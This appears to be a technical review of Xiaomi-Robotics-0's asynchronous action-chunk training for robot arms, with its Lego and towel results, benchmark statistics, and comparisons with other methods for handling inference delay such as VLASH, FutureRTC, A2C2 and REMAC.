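Weighting can also distort how often the robot takes a particular action. Suppose the camera images don't show whether the gripper holds the brick, and demonstrators turn back in one case out of 50. If that case has a weight of 5.2 and the others have a weight of 1, it makes up 5.2 of the total weight of 54.2, or nearly 10%. The robot would learn to turn back about five times as often as the demonstrators did. If the images do show that the gripper is empty, this distortion largely disappears, because the network can learn a separate response for each situation.

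### Hiding part of the prefix

The project page lists one more technique, in which the training program masks random actions in the prefix but always leaves the final few visible. The text of the technical report does not mention this technique, so it is unclear whether the robots in the published tests used a model trained this way.

The last two actions of the prefix matter most for a smooth join because they are enough to determine where the arm will be and how fast it is moving. Earlier actions mainly show the shape of the movement. Six actions from a towel fling might be enough for the network to recognise the fling and continue it, whereas the last two show only a hand moving at a certain speed. If the earlier actions are often missing in training, this pushes the network to get the rest of its information from the images.

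The model can still extend a straight line without the hidden actions, though. In the brick example, the heights 5 and 6 are enough to predict 7, 8 and 9. Masking can therefore make a complicated movement harder to copy, but it doesn't prevent the simplest form of the shortcut. It also hides little in a prefix of three actions, the minimum for Xiaomi's latency. If "the final few" actions that stay visible means two, only one can be hidden. Masking has more effect on the longer prefixes, of up to six actions, that also occur in training.

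Imitation-learning researchers have hidden parts of the input before. *GABRIL* (2025) describes an earlier method, OREO, that identifies objects in an image and masks all the pixels of randomly chosen ones, so that a policy can't depend on a single misleading object. Allshire and colleagues leave out the joint state in a tenth of their training examples.

Xiaomi's training examples with a prefix of length zero do the most to discourage copying, because the network has to produce the whole chunk without any committed actions. They give it practice at acting on the images alone. That practice may not carry over to examples with a prefix, since a network that can recognise a prefix may still copy it and rely on the images only when there isn't one. The bottle example fits this, as about one in eight of the training examples for Allshire and colleagues' model also had no prefix.

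### No separate tests of the remedies

Cai and colleagues compared their complete method with a version trained by training-time RTC. The complete method had higher throughput on both robot tasks, which is evidence for the combination. They report no results without the mask or without the loss weighting, so the improvement could come mostly from either one or from the two together. They also don't state whether the training-time RTC version included the offset.

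The tests on new tasks in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* can't show how much the asynchronous training contributes either, because Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and its successor both had the same asynchronous training. Xiaomi evidently considers the recipe worth keeping.

Repeating the work requires three missing details: the window w, the formula for the loss weights, and the rate at which the program masks the prefix. The post-training code of 27 April is the obvious place to look for them, although it is for the earbud task.

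Leaving out each of the four remedies in turn would take four more training runs per task. Allshire and colleagues' comparison needs no further training, only a finished model. Researchers could have Xiaomi's model generate two chunks from the same images of an empty gripper, one with a rising prefix and one without, and find the step at which the gripper turns back towards the brick in each. If the remedies work, the prefix should delay that turn by only a few steps.

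## What the Lego and towel tests show

The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* compares four systems on two tasks, taking Lego structures apart and folding towels. Xiaomi's full method had the highest throughput on both, although the towel result comes from only one hour of folding per system.

### Two tasks for two arms

The robot has two arms with six degrees of freedom each, enough to bring a gripper to any position and angle within reach. In the Lego task, it pulls structures apart into single bricks and drops each into the bin for its colour. The two grippers have to work together while the bricks are still attached, so a small error in one grasp also affects the other gripper.

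Each system went through 30 Lego trials with a total of 417 bricks:

| Setting | Bricks per trial | Trials | Bricks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One structure of 5 bricks, three designs | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| One structure of 10 bricks, three designs | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| One structure of 20 bricks, three designs | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Single bricks and groups of two or three | 34 | 3 | 102 |

The success rate is the share of bricks that end up in the right bin. Throughput is the number of correctly sorted bricks divided by the total time.

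In the towel task, the robot takes a towel from a tray, flattens it, folds it in half twice and puts it aside. Wrinkles and overlapping layers hide parts of the cloth from the cameras. Each system ran continuously for two 30-minute sessions, using six different towels. Attempts longer than two minutes counted as failures. For towels, Cai and colleagues report only throughput, so a higher number could mean faster folding, fewer failures or both.

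Operators controlled the arms remotely to record 338 hours of Lego demonstrations and 400 hours of towel folding. The technical report doesn't specify whether the test towels and Lego designs also appeared in these recordings.

Xiaomi adapted π0.5 to each task using Physical Intelligence's published code and the same training settings it used for its own model. It ran π0.5 synchronously. The other three systems are versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-0. One runs synchronously, one runs asynchronously after training-time RTC, and the full method runs asynchronously with the added measures against copying.

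### Towels: 1.2 a minute against 1.0

The full method folded 1.2 towels a minute, and each of the other systems folded about one. That is 50 seconds per towel instead of about 60, including time lost on failed attempts.

| Systems compared | What differs | Towels per minute |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 and synchronous Xiaomi | The model and its general training | about 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Synchronous Xiaomi and training-time RTC | Pauses, and prefixes in training | about 1.0 and 1.0 |
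| Training-time RTC and full method | The remedies against copying | about 1.0 and 1.2 |
| Synchronous Xiaomi and full method | Pauses, prefixes and remedies together | about 1.0 and 1.2 |

With training-time RTC, the robot no longer paused, but it folded towels no faster than the synchronous robot. Removing pauses alone therefore can't produce the full method's gain.

Removing the pauses may still account for much of that gain. If the robot carries out 15 actions per chunk, removing them should make it 16% faster, which would raise its rate from 1 towel a minute to 1.16, close to the full method's result. The training-time RTC version should have had the same advantage, so it probably lost about as much time in some other way. For example, 30 towels take 26 minutes at 1.16 a minute, and two failed attempts of two minutes each would use up the rest of a half-hour session, bringing the average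 back to 1 towel a minute.

### The repeated fling

The training-time RTC version did lose time this way. The robot flings a towel to flatten it, but the fling can't open the towel if a gripper has caught several layers. The robot should then let go and take a new grip. Cai and colleagues report that the training-time RTC version often repeated the fling over and over instead, which they take as a sign of the copying shortcut. The full method avoided these loops.

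The network probably repeats the fling because it recognises the motion from the prefix and completes it. Literally copying the prefix would not produce a loop, because the prefix lasts at most 0.2 seconds and extending it would keep the hands moving in the same direction. To fling again, the arms have to reverse and start over.

A lack of memory may also contribute to the loops, but it can't be the whole explanation, because none of the Xiaomi versions has a memory of earlier attempts and the full method still avoided the loops. After a failed fling, the bunched-up towel may look much as it did before, so a network that receives only the current images could produce another fling even without a prefix.

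Counting the loops in each version would help separate these causes, especially for the synchronous robot, which receives no prefix. If that robot never got stuck in the same situation, that would be good evidence that the prefix causes the loops. Cai and colleagues describe the loops only for the training-time RTC version and don't count them.

The full method may also have gained from the extra weight its training put on large errors, which the synchronous version's training lacked. This weighting might teach the network to handle difficult grasps better, which would help a robot whether or not it pauses. Xiaomi could check this by training a synchronous version with the same weighting.

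### Lego: higher throughput, slightly lower success

In the Lego task, all four systems had similar success rates, with the two synchronous ones slightly ahead. The full method had the highest throughput. It beat the training-time RTC version, which also ran without pauses, so the remedies seem to have helped here too. The synchronous version of Xiaomi's model had higher throughput than π0.5.

Cai and colleagues attribute the lower success of the asynchronous systems to slower reactions. The systems grasped less precisely, which built up tension between the bricks and the gripper fingers, and some bricks shot out of the workspace. This is physically plausible, because a gripper that closes slightly off-centre pushes a brick sideways while the studs still hold it, and the force is released suddenly when the brick comes loose.

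The robot can retry a missed grasp, but it can't recover a brick that leaves the workspace. Losing a brick lowers throughput less than it lowers the success rate, because the robot no longer spends time sorting that brick. Suppose a robot has 20 bricks and needs 10 seconds to sort each one. Sorting them all takes 200 seconds, or 6 bricks a minute. If two bricks fly off after 5 seconds of handling each, the robot sorts 18 in 190 seconds, or 5.7 a minute, so throughput falls by about 5% while the success rate falls by 10%.

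An asynchronous robot can therefore lose some bricks and still have higher throughput than a synchronous one. That may be acceptable for toy bricks, but a factory could lose more from one damaged part than it gains by saving several seconds.

The lost precision may come from the training rather than from the cause Xiaomi suggests. Both asynchronous versions were trained with prefixes, which may have given the network less practice at the start of a chunk, as Physical Intelligence suspected in its own simulations. Running an asynchronously trained model in synchronous mode, with no prefix, would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the grasps became precise again, the cause would be the way the robot runs, but otherwise it would more likely be the training.

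The comparison with π0.5 is about the models, not asynchronous execution, since both systems pause to plan. It also favours Xiaomi, which used its Lego and towel recordings in both general training and later adaptation, while π0.5 learned the tasks only during adaptation. At 30 time steps a second, the recordings make up about 80 million of the roughly 200 million steps of robot data. The Lego result therefore doesn't show that Xiaomi's architecture is better. On towels, Xiaomi's synchronous version had no clear lead despite the extra training.

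### How much could be chance

At 1.2 towels a minute, the full method folded about 72 towels in its hour of testing. Each of the others folded about 60. If towels were finished at completely random times, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(72 + 60) ≈ 11.5

The measured difference is 12, about one standard error. Two equally fast systems would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

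But a robot that folds towels one after another works more regularly than that. The error shrinks in proportion to c, the standard deviation of the time between finished towels divided by its average:

standard error ≈ c · √(72 + 60)

| c | Standard error of the difference | Difference of 12 towels, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (completely random) | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

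Failures make the times vary more. If a successful fold takes 50 seconds, give or take 10, and one attempt in 20 fails after two minutes, c is about 0.5. With that value, the full method leads by 2.1 standard errors, so the lead is probably real, but the evidence isn't strong. If the rates stayed the same over three hours of testing per system, the lead would be 3.6 standard errors.

Rounding adds some uncertainty. A rate of 1.2 could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25, or 69 to 75 towels, and the "1" for the other systems is rounded even more coarsely. But three different systems had about the same rate, which suggests that chance variation was modest.

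Folding more towels would not reveal every source of variation. Results may vary between sessions because of lighting or how someone refills the tray, and it is hard to tell by how much with only two sessions per system. Training also varies, because the network sees examples in a random order and with random noise. The technical report describes no repeated training runs. If Xiaomi trained each version only once, one of them may have turned out better than its method usually does.

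The Lego test has more items, but the differences in success are smaller. If two systems each sorted about 90% of 417 bricks, and each brick's outcome were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 percentage points. But outcomes within a structure aren't independent, because a bad grasp can affect neighbouring bricks. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between bricks in the same trial, the standard error would rise to about 3 points. A slight lead for the synchronous systems could easily be due to chance. Even if all four systems were equally good, the two synchronous ones would take the top two places one time in six.

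Every system was tested on the same Lego settings, so trial-by-trial results would allow a more sensitive comparison. Some structures are harder than others, and comparing the systems structure by structure would remove that variation. Comparing them towel by towel would help for the same reason, since the six towels probably differ in how easily they unfold.

### Smoothness and reaction time

Cai and colleagues report no direct measure of smoothness. Throughput is an indirect measure, because jerky movements can cause mistakes that slow the robot down, but a robot that moves smoothly doesn't always finish sooner than one that moves jerkily.

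The controller's record of commands would be enough for a simple measure. For three successive target positions, the acceleration they demand is

(a_(i+1) − 2a_i + a_(i−1)) / Δt²

where Δt is one control step. If a hand's targets are 4, 5 and 6 centimetres, the result is zero. If the last target is 8 instead, the result is 2 centimetres divided by (1/30 second)², or 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. Engineers could compare this number at the joins between chunks with its usual value inside a chunk. If the prefix works, the two should be about the same.

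Xiaomi also reports no reaction times, although it attributes the loss of Lego precision to slower reactions. Researchers could move a brick while the gripper approaches it and measure how long the arm takes to change direction. The same test would show whether the robot reacts faster with the remedies than with training-time RTC.

Unlike Physical Intelligence, Xiaomi didn't vary the delay. The Lego and towel results therefore don't show how well the robot works with a delay of 200 milliseconds, the longest its training covers. Running the model on a smaller computer might cause a delay that long.

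Videos on the *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* project page give some evidence that the robot responds to what its cameras show. It changes its grip after a failed grasp. When a corner of the towel is hidden, it flings the towel with one hand to expose the corner, and when it picks up two towels, it puts one back before folding the other. A robot that only continued its previous movement couldn't do these things. But the videos are selected highlights, and the page doesn't report how often such corrections succeed or whether the training-time RTC version makes them too.

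### Why the simulation scores don't measure delay

Xiaomi also tested the model on three simulated benchmarks, LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. In CALVIN, the robot receives chains of five instructions and is scored on how many it completes in a row, with 1,000 chains per test. SimplerEnv simulates two real robots, Google's and a small arm called WidowX, to test models trained on recordings of those robots.

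The model beat the average score of every other system in Xiaomi's comparison. Its closest competitors were two other VLAs, EO-1 and FLOWER.

| Benchmark | Actions per chunk | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 10 | 98.7% | 98.2% (EO-1) |
| CALVIN, test environment included in training | 10 | 4.80 of 5 | 4.67 (FLOWER) |
| CALVIN, new test environment | 10 | 4.75 of 5 | 4.53 (FLOWER) |
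| SimplerEnv, Google robot, matched appearance | 4 | 85.5% | 76.5% (EO-1) |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied appearance | 4 | 74.7% | 63.0% (EO-1) |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 4 | 79.2% | 72.7% (EO-1) |

These scores are evidence that the network can interpret images and instructions and choose suitable actions, but not that asynchronous execution works. In the standard versions of these benchmarks, the simulator advances only when it receives an action, so the arm and all the objects stay frozen while the network computes. A model that took eight seconds per chunk would score the same as one that took 80 milliseconds, provided it produced the same actions.

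The pause also does no harm in such a simulation, because no simulated time passes between the last action of one chunk and the first of the next. Even a moving object keeps the same speed. To study delay, researchers have to keep the simulation running during inference, as Wen and colleagues did.

The chunk lengths also suggest that Xiaomi did not use its asynchronous training for all of these tests. In SimplerEnv, a chunk has only four actions, while the prefix in that training can be up to six actions long. Cai and colleagues report only one version of their model for each benchmark, so readers can't tell from the scores what the remedies contribute either.

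Some of the model's leads are less certain than they look. Its four WidowX scores are 95.8%, 62.5%, 75% and 83.3%, which match 23, 15, 18 and 20 successes out of 24. If each task was run 24 times, there were 96 trials in total, and the standard error of Xiaomi's score alone would be about 4 percentage points, compared with a lead of 6.5 points. On LIBERO, the best models all score so close to 100% that there is little difference between them.

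### Earbuds, after 20 hours of data

In April 2026, Xiaomi added a demonstration in which the robot puts earbuds into their charging case. According to the *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* project page, the company adapted the model with 20 hours of data, and the robot inserted three sets in a row without a failure. It had to tell the left earbud from the right and place each in the matching slot.

A summary of Xiaomi's announcement, also titled *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, describes a gap of less than a millimetre between the earbud and its slot. The case is so smooth that the earbud slides on contact, and the robot has to correct its position quickly. The robot ran asynchronously, with the same random masking of the prefix and remedies against copying.

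Despite the precision lost in the Lego task, grasps under asynchronous execution can apparently still be precise enough for fine work, since the robot inserted the earbuds. Xiaomi didn't show a synchronous robot doing the same task, so asynchronous execution may still be less precise.

Three successes are too few to estimate reliability. A robot that completes only 37% of sets would manage three in a row about 5% of the time, and a company can choose which run to show. The amount of data is more informative. Twenty hours of earbud data is 6% of what Xiaomi recorded for Lego, and the data the company collected itself for general training covered two other tasks. Another laboratory might therefore be able to teach the model a new task without recording hundreds of hours, although it would probably need more data for a different robot.

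### A car factory and two competitions

A trial in a car factory used the model for a longer job. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) describes a robot that places nuts on positioning pins while the pins' magnetic force pulls the nuts out of line. It installed the nuts on both sides at once in 90.2% of attempts and kept up with the production line's fastest cycle of 76 seconds. If the two sides fail independently, each succeeds in about 95% of attempts.

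These figures come from Xiaomi. The robot also used a second model, TacRefineNet, which adjusts the grip by touch, so the success rate doesn't measure Xiaomi-Robotics-0 alone. The robot met the cycle time, which is consistent with the claim that the model is fast enough for practical work. But without a synchronous robot on the same line for comparison, we can't tell how much planning while moving helped.

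Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Team Wins Double Champion* reports that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, announced two wins in outside robotics competitions. In a contest of 30 difficult real-world tasks at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, the company's entry came first with a success rate of 40.89%, the only one above 40%. In a contest at the ICRA robotics conference, its team succeeded in 94% of attempts, 10 percentage points ahead of second place. The CVPR result can't be counted as a test of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, because Xiaomi entered anonymously as "my16", which doesn't identify the model, and by June 2026 the company was close to releasing the successor model.

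## Other ways to act during inference, and how they compare

Xiaomi handles the inference delay by giving the model the actions that the arm will carry out during inference. Other methods predict where the arm will be, correct actions after the model has produced them, generate actions in a stream, or change when inference starts. SmolVLA has the simplest scheme. According to *React When You Need To* (2026), it uses the naive switching described earlier, going directly from one chunk to the next.

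### Predicting where the arm will be

*VLASH* uses the fact that the arm's movement during inference is already fixed. If the actions are displacements, the software adds them to the current state s:

ŝ = s + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_Δ

If the actions are target positions, the last one carried out during inference serves as the estimate of where the robot will be. Suppose the hand is at the 20-centimetre mark and will move 1 centimetre in each of the next three control steps. The model receives images with the hand at 20 centimetres and a state that puts it at 23. It plans from 23, and the robot carries out the new chunk from its first action.

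An ordinary VLA does this badly because it relies mostly on the images and little on the state. VLASH's training therefore pairs each set of images with several later states from the same demonstration and the actions that followed each state. The same images now have several correct sets of actions, so the model must use the state to choose between them. The training program processes the images once for all these combinations, which cut the time per training step from 421 to 129 milliseconds in a test with π0.5.

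This method corrects the arm's position but not its route. An arm passing over an obstacle would start the new chunk at the right height, but the model could still send it back down. Xiaomi's three-action prefix also contains the arm's direction and speed, so it constrains the route more, but a single position gives the network less to copy. Both methods leave the images unchanged and add almost nothing to the inference time.

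With π0.5 on the simulated LIBERO tasks, *VLASH* reports 96.8% success for synchronous execution, 97.1% at a delay of two steps and 94.6% at three. In table tennis, the robot returned 11 of 20 balls with VLASH and none with synchronous execution, naive switching or RTC. RTC's slower inference can't fully explain the gap, because the robot also returned none with naive switching, which adds no computation. The comparison doesn't include training-time RTC.

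Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, also predict what the cameras will see. Their method leaves the VLA unchanged and adds two small networks:

1. The first network corrects the predicted arm position, because a real arm doesn't follow its commands exactly.
2. The second takes the image features that the VLA has computed and shifts those belonging to the moving arm to where the arm will be. It also fills in the background that the arm uncovers.
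3. The VLA receives the predicted features and position and plans from that moment.

The two networks add about 3 milliseconds. They base their prediction on the robot's own actions, so it can work well when the arm causes most of the change in the picture. They can't predict that a brick will slip during inference, because the committed actions contain no sign of it. FutureRTC also has no prefix, so the unchanged VLA can still choose another route from the predicted position.

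At a delay of five steps, SmolVLA succeeded in 75.8% of LIBERO trials with the full method and 70.3% with naive switching, which skips outdated actions. The full method's advantage was therefore 5.5 percentage points. An ablation in the paper shows larger gains at the same delay, with success rising from 26.1% without either prediction to 45.9% with the corrected position and 74.1% with predicted images as well. These results seem to show that predicting the images matters far more than predicting the position, but the version without predictions started each chunk at its first action, which was five steps out of date.

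### Correcting actions after planning

A2C2, which Sendai and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a small network that runs at every control step. Agouzoul describes the calculation as

a_executed = a_planned + Δa

The small network computes Δa from the newest observation, the planned action, that action's position in the chunk, the instruction and some of the large model's internal features. If a brick moves a centimetre while the gripper approaches, the network can start shifting the target at the next control step. With Xiaomi's method, the arm continues towards the old position until a new chunk arrives.

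A2C2 therefore corrects for old observations most directly. It has no separate mechanism for joining chunks, but adjusting both chunks towards the right action for the current scene should make them agree better. It probably can't fix a plan that has become entirely wrong, because it only adjusts the planned actions.

In Agouzoul's version for SmolVLA, the correction network has 32 million parameters and takes 7.3 milliseconds per action on an RTX 3090, which fits easily into Xiaomi's 33-millisecond control step. Over 15 actions, it would add 109 milliseconds of computation to the 80 that Xiaomi's model needs, and some of it would have to share the GPU with the large model while that model is running.

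In REMAC, a masked action chunking method from Wang and colleagues, the training loss ignores a random number of actions at the start of each chunk, as in training-time RTC. REMAC also gradually replaces the recorded actions in the network's input with the original model's predictions, while still training the network to produce the demonstrator's actions. This addresses a weakness of Xiaomi's training, in which the prefix always comes from a demonstrator. The images still come from demonstrations, so the network doesn't train on scenes created by its own mistakes.

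On the robot, REMAC keeps the committed actions fixed while the model generates the rest. Its extra training changes a set of parameters at most 1.5% the size of the model, and engineers can merge the changes into the model to avoid slowing inference. REMAC doesn't update the images.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of REMAC on Kinetix, the simulated benchmark of throwing, catching and balancing tasks that Black and colleagues also used. At a delay of three steps, naive switching solved 52.5% of the tasks. Leaving the first actions out of the loss raised this to 72.9%, adding the model's own predictions raised it to 76.2%, and adding another loss term raised it to 81.7%.

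The last gain is puzzling. The further term compares two corrections to the original model's output ũ, the one the network makes (û − ũ) and the one it should make (u − ũ). But

(u − ũ) − (û − ũ) = u − û

so ũ cancels out, and the term as printed is the same as the main loss. It only doubles the weight of that loss. The improvement may come from this doubling, from a detail of the program that the formula leaves out, or from variation between training runs.

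### A softer prefix

Soft RTC, the soft-prefix method from *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*, puts a transition of a few actions between the fixed prefix and the free actions. On the robot, the software mixes the old plan into this transition before every flow step. The method needs no backpropagation. It took 4% to 5% longer than the ordinary model to generate a chunk, while the original RTC took about 2.6 times as long as the ordinary model.

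In Kinetix, a short transition solved 80.9% of the tasks, practically the same as the hard prefix's 81.5%. A longer transition solved 78.1%, but at long delays it reduced jerk, the change in acceleration from one step to the next, by 9.6% compared with the hard prefix. These small differences are uncertain because the paper compares selected training runs rather than averages over several. On a physical robot, the hard prefix succeeded in 9 of 10 sorting trials, the soft prefix in 8, and the ordinary model in 6.

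Soft RTC extends the old plan's influence to later actions, whereas Xiaomi's Λ-shape mask is meant to limit that influence. Soft RTC may work better when the old plan is still good, because following it for longer gives smoother movement. The Λ-shape mask may work better when the robot has just missed a brick and needs to abandon the old plan as soon as possible. Neither method gives the model newer images, so the model can't detect the miss until the next inference.

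Another 2026 paper, *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, also moves the work into training. Jiang and colleagues group it with methods that need an extra training stage.

### Generating actions in a stream

Xiaomi's model takes all five flow-matching steps before it outputs any action. *RAVEL* (2026) instead spreads the steps over time. It keeps a buffer of future actions, with the nearly finished ones at the front and the noisiest at the back. At every control step, the network refines every action in the buffer once, sends the first one to the robot and adds fresh noise at the end.

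With a buffer of five actions, for example, each action would enter as noise and reach the robot after five denoising steps. The next action to be executed always needs only one more step. The plan is never replaced all at once, so a sudden change of route is less likely. New images can also influence partly denoised actions, though presumably not by much when an action is almost finished.

The vision-language part limits how much time this saves. If each flow step in Xiaomi's DiT takes about 2.3 milliseconds, as in π0.5, skipping four of the five steps before the first action would save about 9 milliseconds, cutting the latency from 80 to 71 milliseconds. That is still longer than two control steps, so the robot would wait until the third tick.

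*FlashVLA* (2026) also streams its actions, and uses a blockwise attention mask to keep them consistent over time. On LIBERO with a one-step delay, it reached 97.8% success, compared with 96.9% for synchronous π0.5, and reduced the average time per control step from 53.8 to 22.1 milliseconds. When the researchers kept the buffer but removed the causal order from the mask, the gains under delay collapsed. This supports Xiaomi's view that the attention pattern matters in asynchronous execution, though the experiment didn't test Xiaomi's mask.

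Other designs let the action network run without waiting for the language model. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) gives its action network a separate image network, so the action network can react to a new image while the language model is still processing an older one. The path from image to action takes 50 milliseconds regardless of the language model's size. In a simulation that kept running during inference, DASH beat synchronous execution by 5.9 percentage points with Qwen3-VL-4B, which is the same size as Xiaomi's language model, and by 1.0 to 3.2 points with models of three other sizes.

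Running the DiT more often wouldn't alone give Xiaomi-Robotics-0 the same benefit, because the DiT would still use the old images.

A fast action network doesn't guarantee a fast robot either. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the action network takes 4.6 milliseconds, while the part that interprets the scene takes 319 milliseconds. With a version of π0.5 split into these two parts, queueing and other overheads limited the server to producing actions 19.7 times a second, and it could not reliably sustain control at 20 steps a second.

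### Starting inference when the scene changes

Most asynchronous robots plan continuously or at fixed intervals. *React When You Need To* instead adapts the schedule to changes in the environment. On a fixed schedule, the robot can't respond to a slipping brick before the next scheduled inference, even if its graphics card is idle. With a perfect detector, the software could start inference as soon as the brick slipped and have a new chunk ready 80 milliseconds later.

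The robot could react almost as quickly by planning continuously, but it would switch chunks ten times a second even when nothing had changed. An event trigger avoids these unnecessary switches and works well as long as it detects the important changes. The robot still needs a prefix or some other way to join the chunks.

The methods differ most in what they do about old observations:

| Method | How chunks fit together | Newer information about the scene | Extra computation on the robot |
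|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA's scheme | no mechanism | none | none |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | fixed prefix, with limits on copying | none | almost none |
| VLASH | plan starts at the predicted arm position | predicted arm position | almost none |
| FutureRTC | plan starts at the predicted arm position | predicted arm position and image features | about 3 ms per chunk |
| A2C2 | no separate mechanism | new images at every control step | a small network at every control step |
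| REMAC | fixed prefix | none | none |
| Soft RTC | fixed prefix and a gradual transition | none | 4% to 5% per chunk |
| RAVEL | one continuous buffer | new images while actions are partly finished | one flow step per control step |

### Four methods under the same conditions

Most of these papers compare a new method with a few older ones, but each paper uses different models and settings. In May 2026, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* implemented RTC, training-time RTC, VLASH and A2C2 in shared codebases and tested them against a naive switching baseline on two benchmarks.

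Agouzoul first used the Kinetix benchmark, running 2,048 trials of each of ten tasks for every setting. Agouzoul tested chunks of 16 actions with delays of up to 8 steps, and chunks of 30 actions with delays of up to 15. In the main test, the simulated robot carried out only as many actions per chunk as the delay required, so it planned as often as possible.

A2C2 did best at nearly every delay. With 16-action chunks and a delay of eight steps, it still solved more than 90% of the tasks, while naive switching solved fewer than 40%. At short delays, VLASH beat both versions of RTC but not A2C2.

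With 30-action chunks, A2C2 again came first, followed by VLASH and training-time RTC. When Agouzoul trained VLASH for delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4, it improved at delays of six steps or more, but its success rate at short delays fell by nearly 10 percentage points. Training-time RTC didn't have this problem. That is reassuring for Xiaomi, whose training covers delays of up to six steps although its robot normally needs three.

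The second benchmark was LIBERO, where SmolVLA took camera images as input and predicted actions in chunks of 50. The robot attempted 40 tasks ten times each at delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 20 steps, and carried out every action in each chunk.

| Method | Success without delay | Success at a delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 | 57–61% | about 56% |
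| VLASH, trained for delays up to 8 | 57–61% | about 55% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 4 | 57–61% | about 49% |
| Training-time RTC, trained for delays up to 4 | about 57% | about 33% |
| Training-time RTC, trained for delays up to 8 | about 60% | about 25% |
| RTC | about 75% | about 20% |
| Naive switching | about 61% | 10–12% |

RTC narrowly beat A2C2 at delays of 0, 1 and 2. From a delay of 4, A2C2 led, with success rates in the mid to high 60s. Agouzoul reports that A2C2 beat the next-best method by about 10 points at delays of 4, 8 and 15. But the paper also reports about 63% for one version of VLASH at a delay of 4, so the margin there must have been smaller.

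With 400 trials per setting, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A2C2's two-point lead over VLASH at a delay of 20 could therefore easily be noise, but the gap between each of them and training-time RTC is far too large to be chance.

The LIBERO results are hard to apply to Xiaomi's robot because the other methods had to carry out 50 actions from a single observation, whereas A2C2 received a new one at every step. At a delay of 20 steps, the last action in a chunk was based on an image 69 steps old. In the earlier example for Xiaomi's robot, which uses steps 3 to 17 of each chunk, the oldest image is only 17 steps old, so A2C2's corrections would probably help less.

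Agouzoul followed the code of VLASH's developers and gave VLASH the true future states from LIBERO's demonstrations, which it wouldn't have on a real robot. The program couldn't predict these states by simply adding the actions to the current state, because LIBERO's actions are velocities and its states are positions. The paper therefore treats VLASH's LIBERO results as an upper limit.

RTC's lead without delay also needs an explanation other than delay compensation. It used the same trained model as A2C2 and still beat naive switching by 14 points. The appendix lists a minimum of 10 executed actions for RTC, while the main test used 50 for all methods. If RTC planned more often, that could explain its lead.

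Agouzoul recommends RTC when retraining isn't possible and the delay is short, training-time RTC when chunks are short, and A2C2 when chunks are long. VLASH suits robots whose future state is easy to predict and whose delay is known in advance. The tests all used constant delays, and none used a physical robot.

### A second comparison, at longer delays

Jiang and colleagues compared more methods on LIBERO, with 25 actions executed per chunk. Their success rates for π0.5 were as follows:

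| Method | Delay of 5 | Delay of 10 | Delay of 15 | Delay of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| RTC | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Training-time RTC | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| REMAC | 90.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 73.9% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

At a delay of five steps, all the methods except FutureRTC scored within three percentage points of each other, with naive switching in the middle. At a delay of 20, methods that only join chunks or correct the arm's position scored several points higher than naive switching, but their scores all fell as the images became older.

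FutureRTC's own developers reported its large lead. They trained the competing training-time methods themselves, except VLASH, for which they used the official LIBERO program. FutureRTC and the methods that need no training used publicly released weights. Part of FutureRTC's lead over the training-time methods may therefore reflect how well each model was trained. This doesn't affect its lead over RTC and naive switching, which used the same weights as FutureRTC.

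The same team also tested a two-armed robot running at 30 steps a second, like Xiaomi's. Its total latency was 170 milliseconds, or about five steps, and the team added 150 milliseconds in a second test. The tasks were stacking plates, hanging cups and folding a towel, with 20 trials each. FutureRTC had the highest success rates and finished fastest, and its lead over naive switching, RTC and VLASH grew with the delay.

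### What this means for a delay of three steps

Xiaomi's arm carries out three old actions before it switches to new ones, which corresponds to a delay of 3 in the simulations. The LIBERO tests don't include that delay. RTC was slightly ahead at a delay of 2 and A2C2 at 4, so the benchmark doesn't show which method is best for Xiaomi's case.

In the Kinetix results, the choice of method matters a great deal at a delay of 3, where REMAC rises from 52.5% to 81.7%. But Kinetix is full of thrown and falling objects, so an action that is correct now may be wrong a tenth of a second later. In LIBERO, objects stay where they are unless the robot moves them. *VLASH* doesn't compare asynchronous methods on LIBERO because it found that they behave similarly there.

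Lego bricks and towels resemble the LIBERO objects in this respect, but grasping a brick accurately may depend more on how the chunks join. Wang and colleagues tested a real arm with a delay of two or three steps, although each of its steps lasted 67 milliseconds. They scored how much of a grasping task the robot completed, over 30 trials per method:

| Method | Easy grasp | Medium grasp | Hard grasp |
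|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.805 | 0.718 | 0.670 |
| Naive switching | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.460 |
| Averaging of overlapping chunks | 0.825 | 0.868 | 0.717 |
| RTC | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.753 |
| REMAC | 0.903 | 0.943 | 0.812 |

In the easy task, naive switching did as well as RTC. In the hard task, the robot had to grasp a Rubik's cube only 1 centimetre narrower than the gripper's opening. Naive switching did much worse there than every other method, including synchronous execution. So at Xiaomi's delay, a way to join chunks is probably worth having for precise work, even if it makes little difference in easier tasks.

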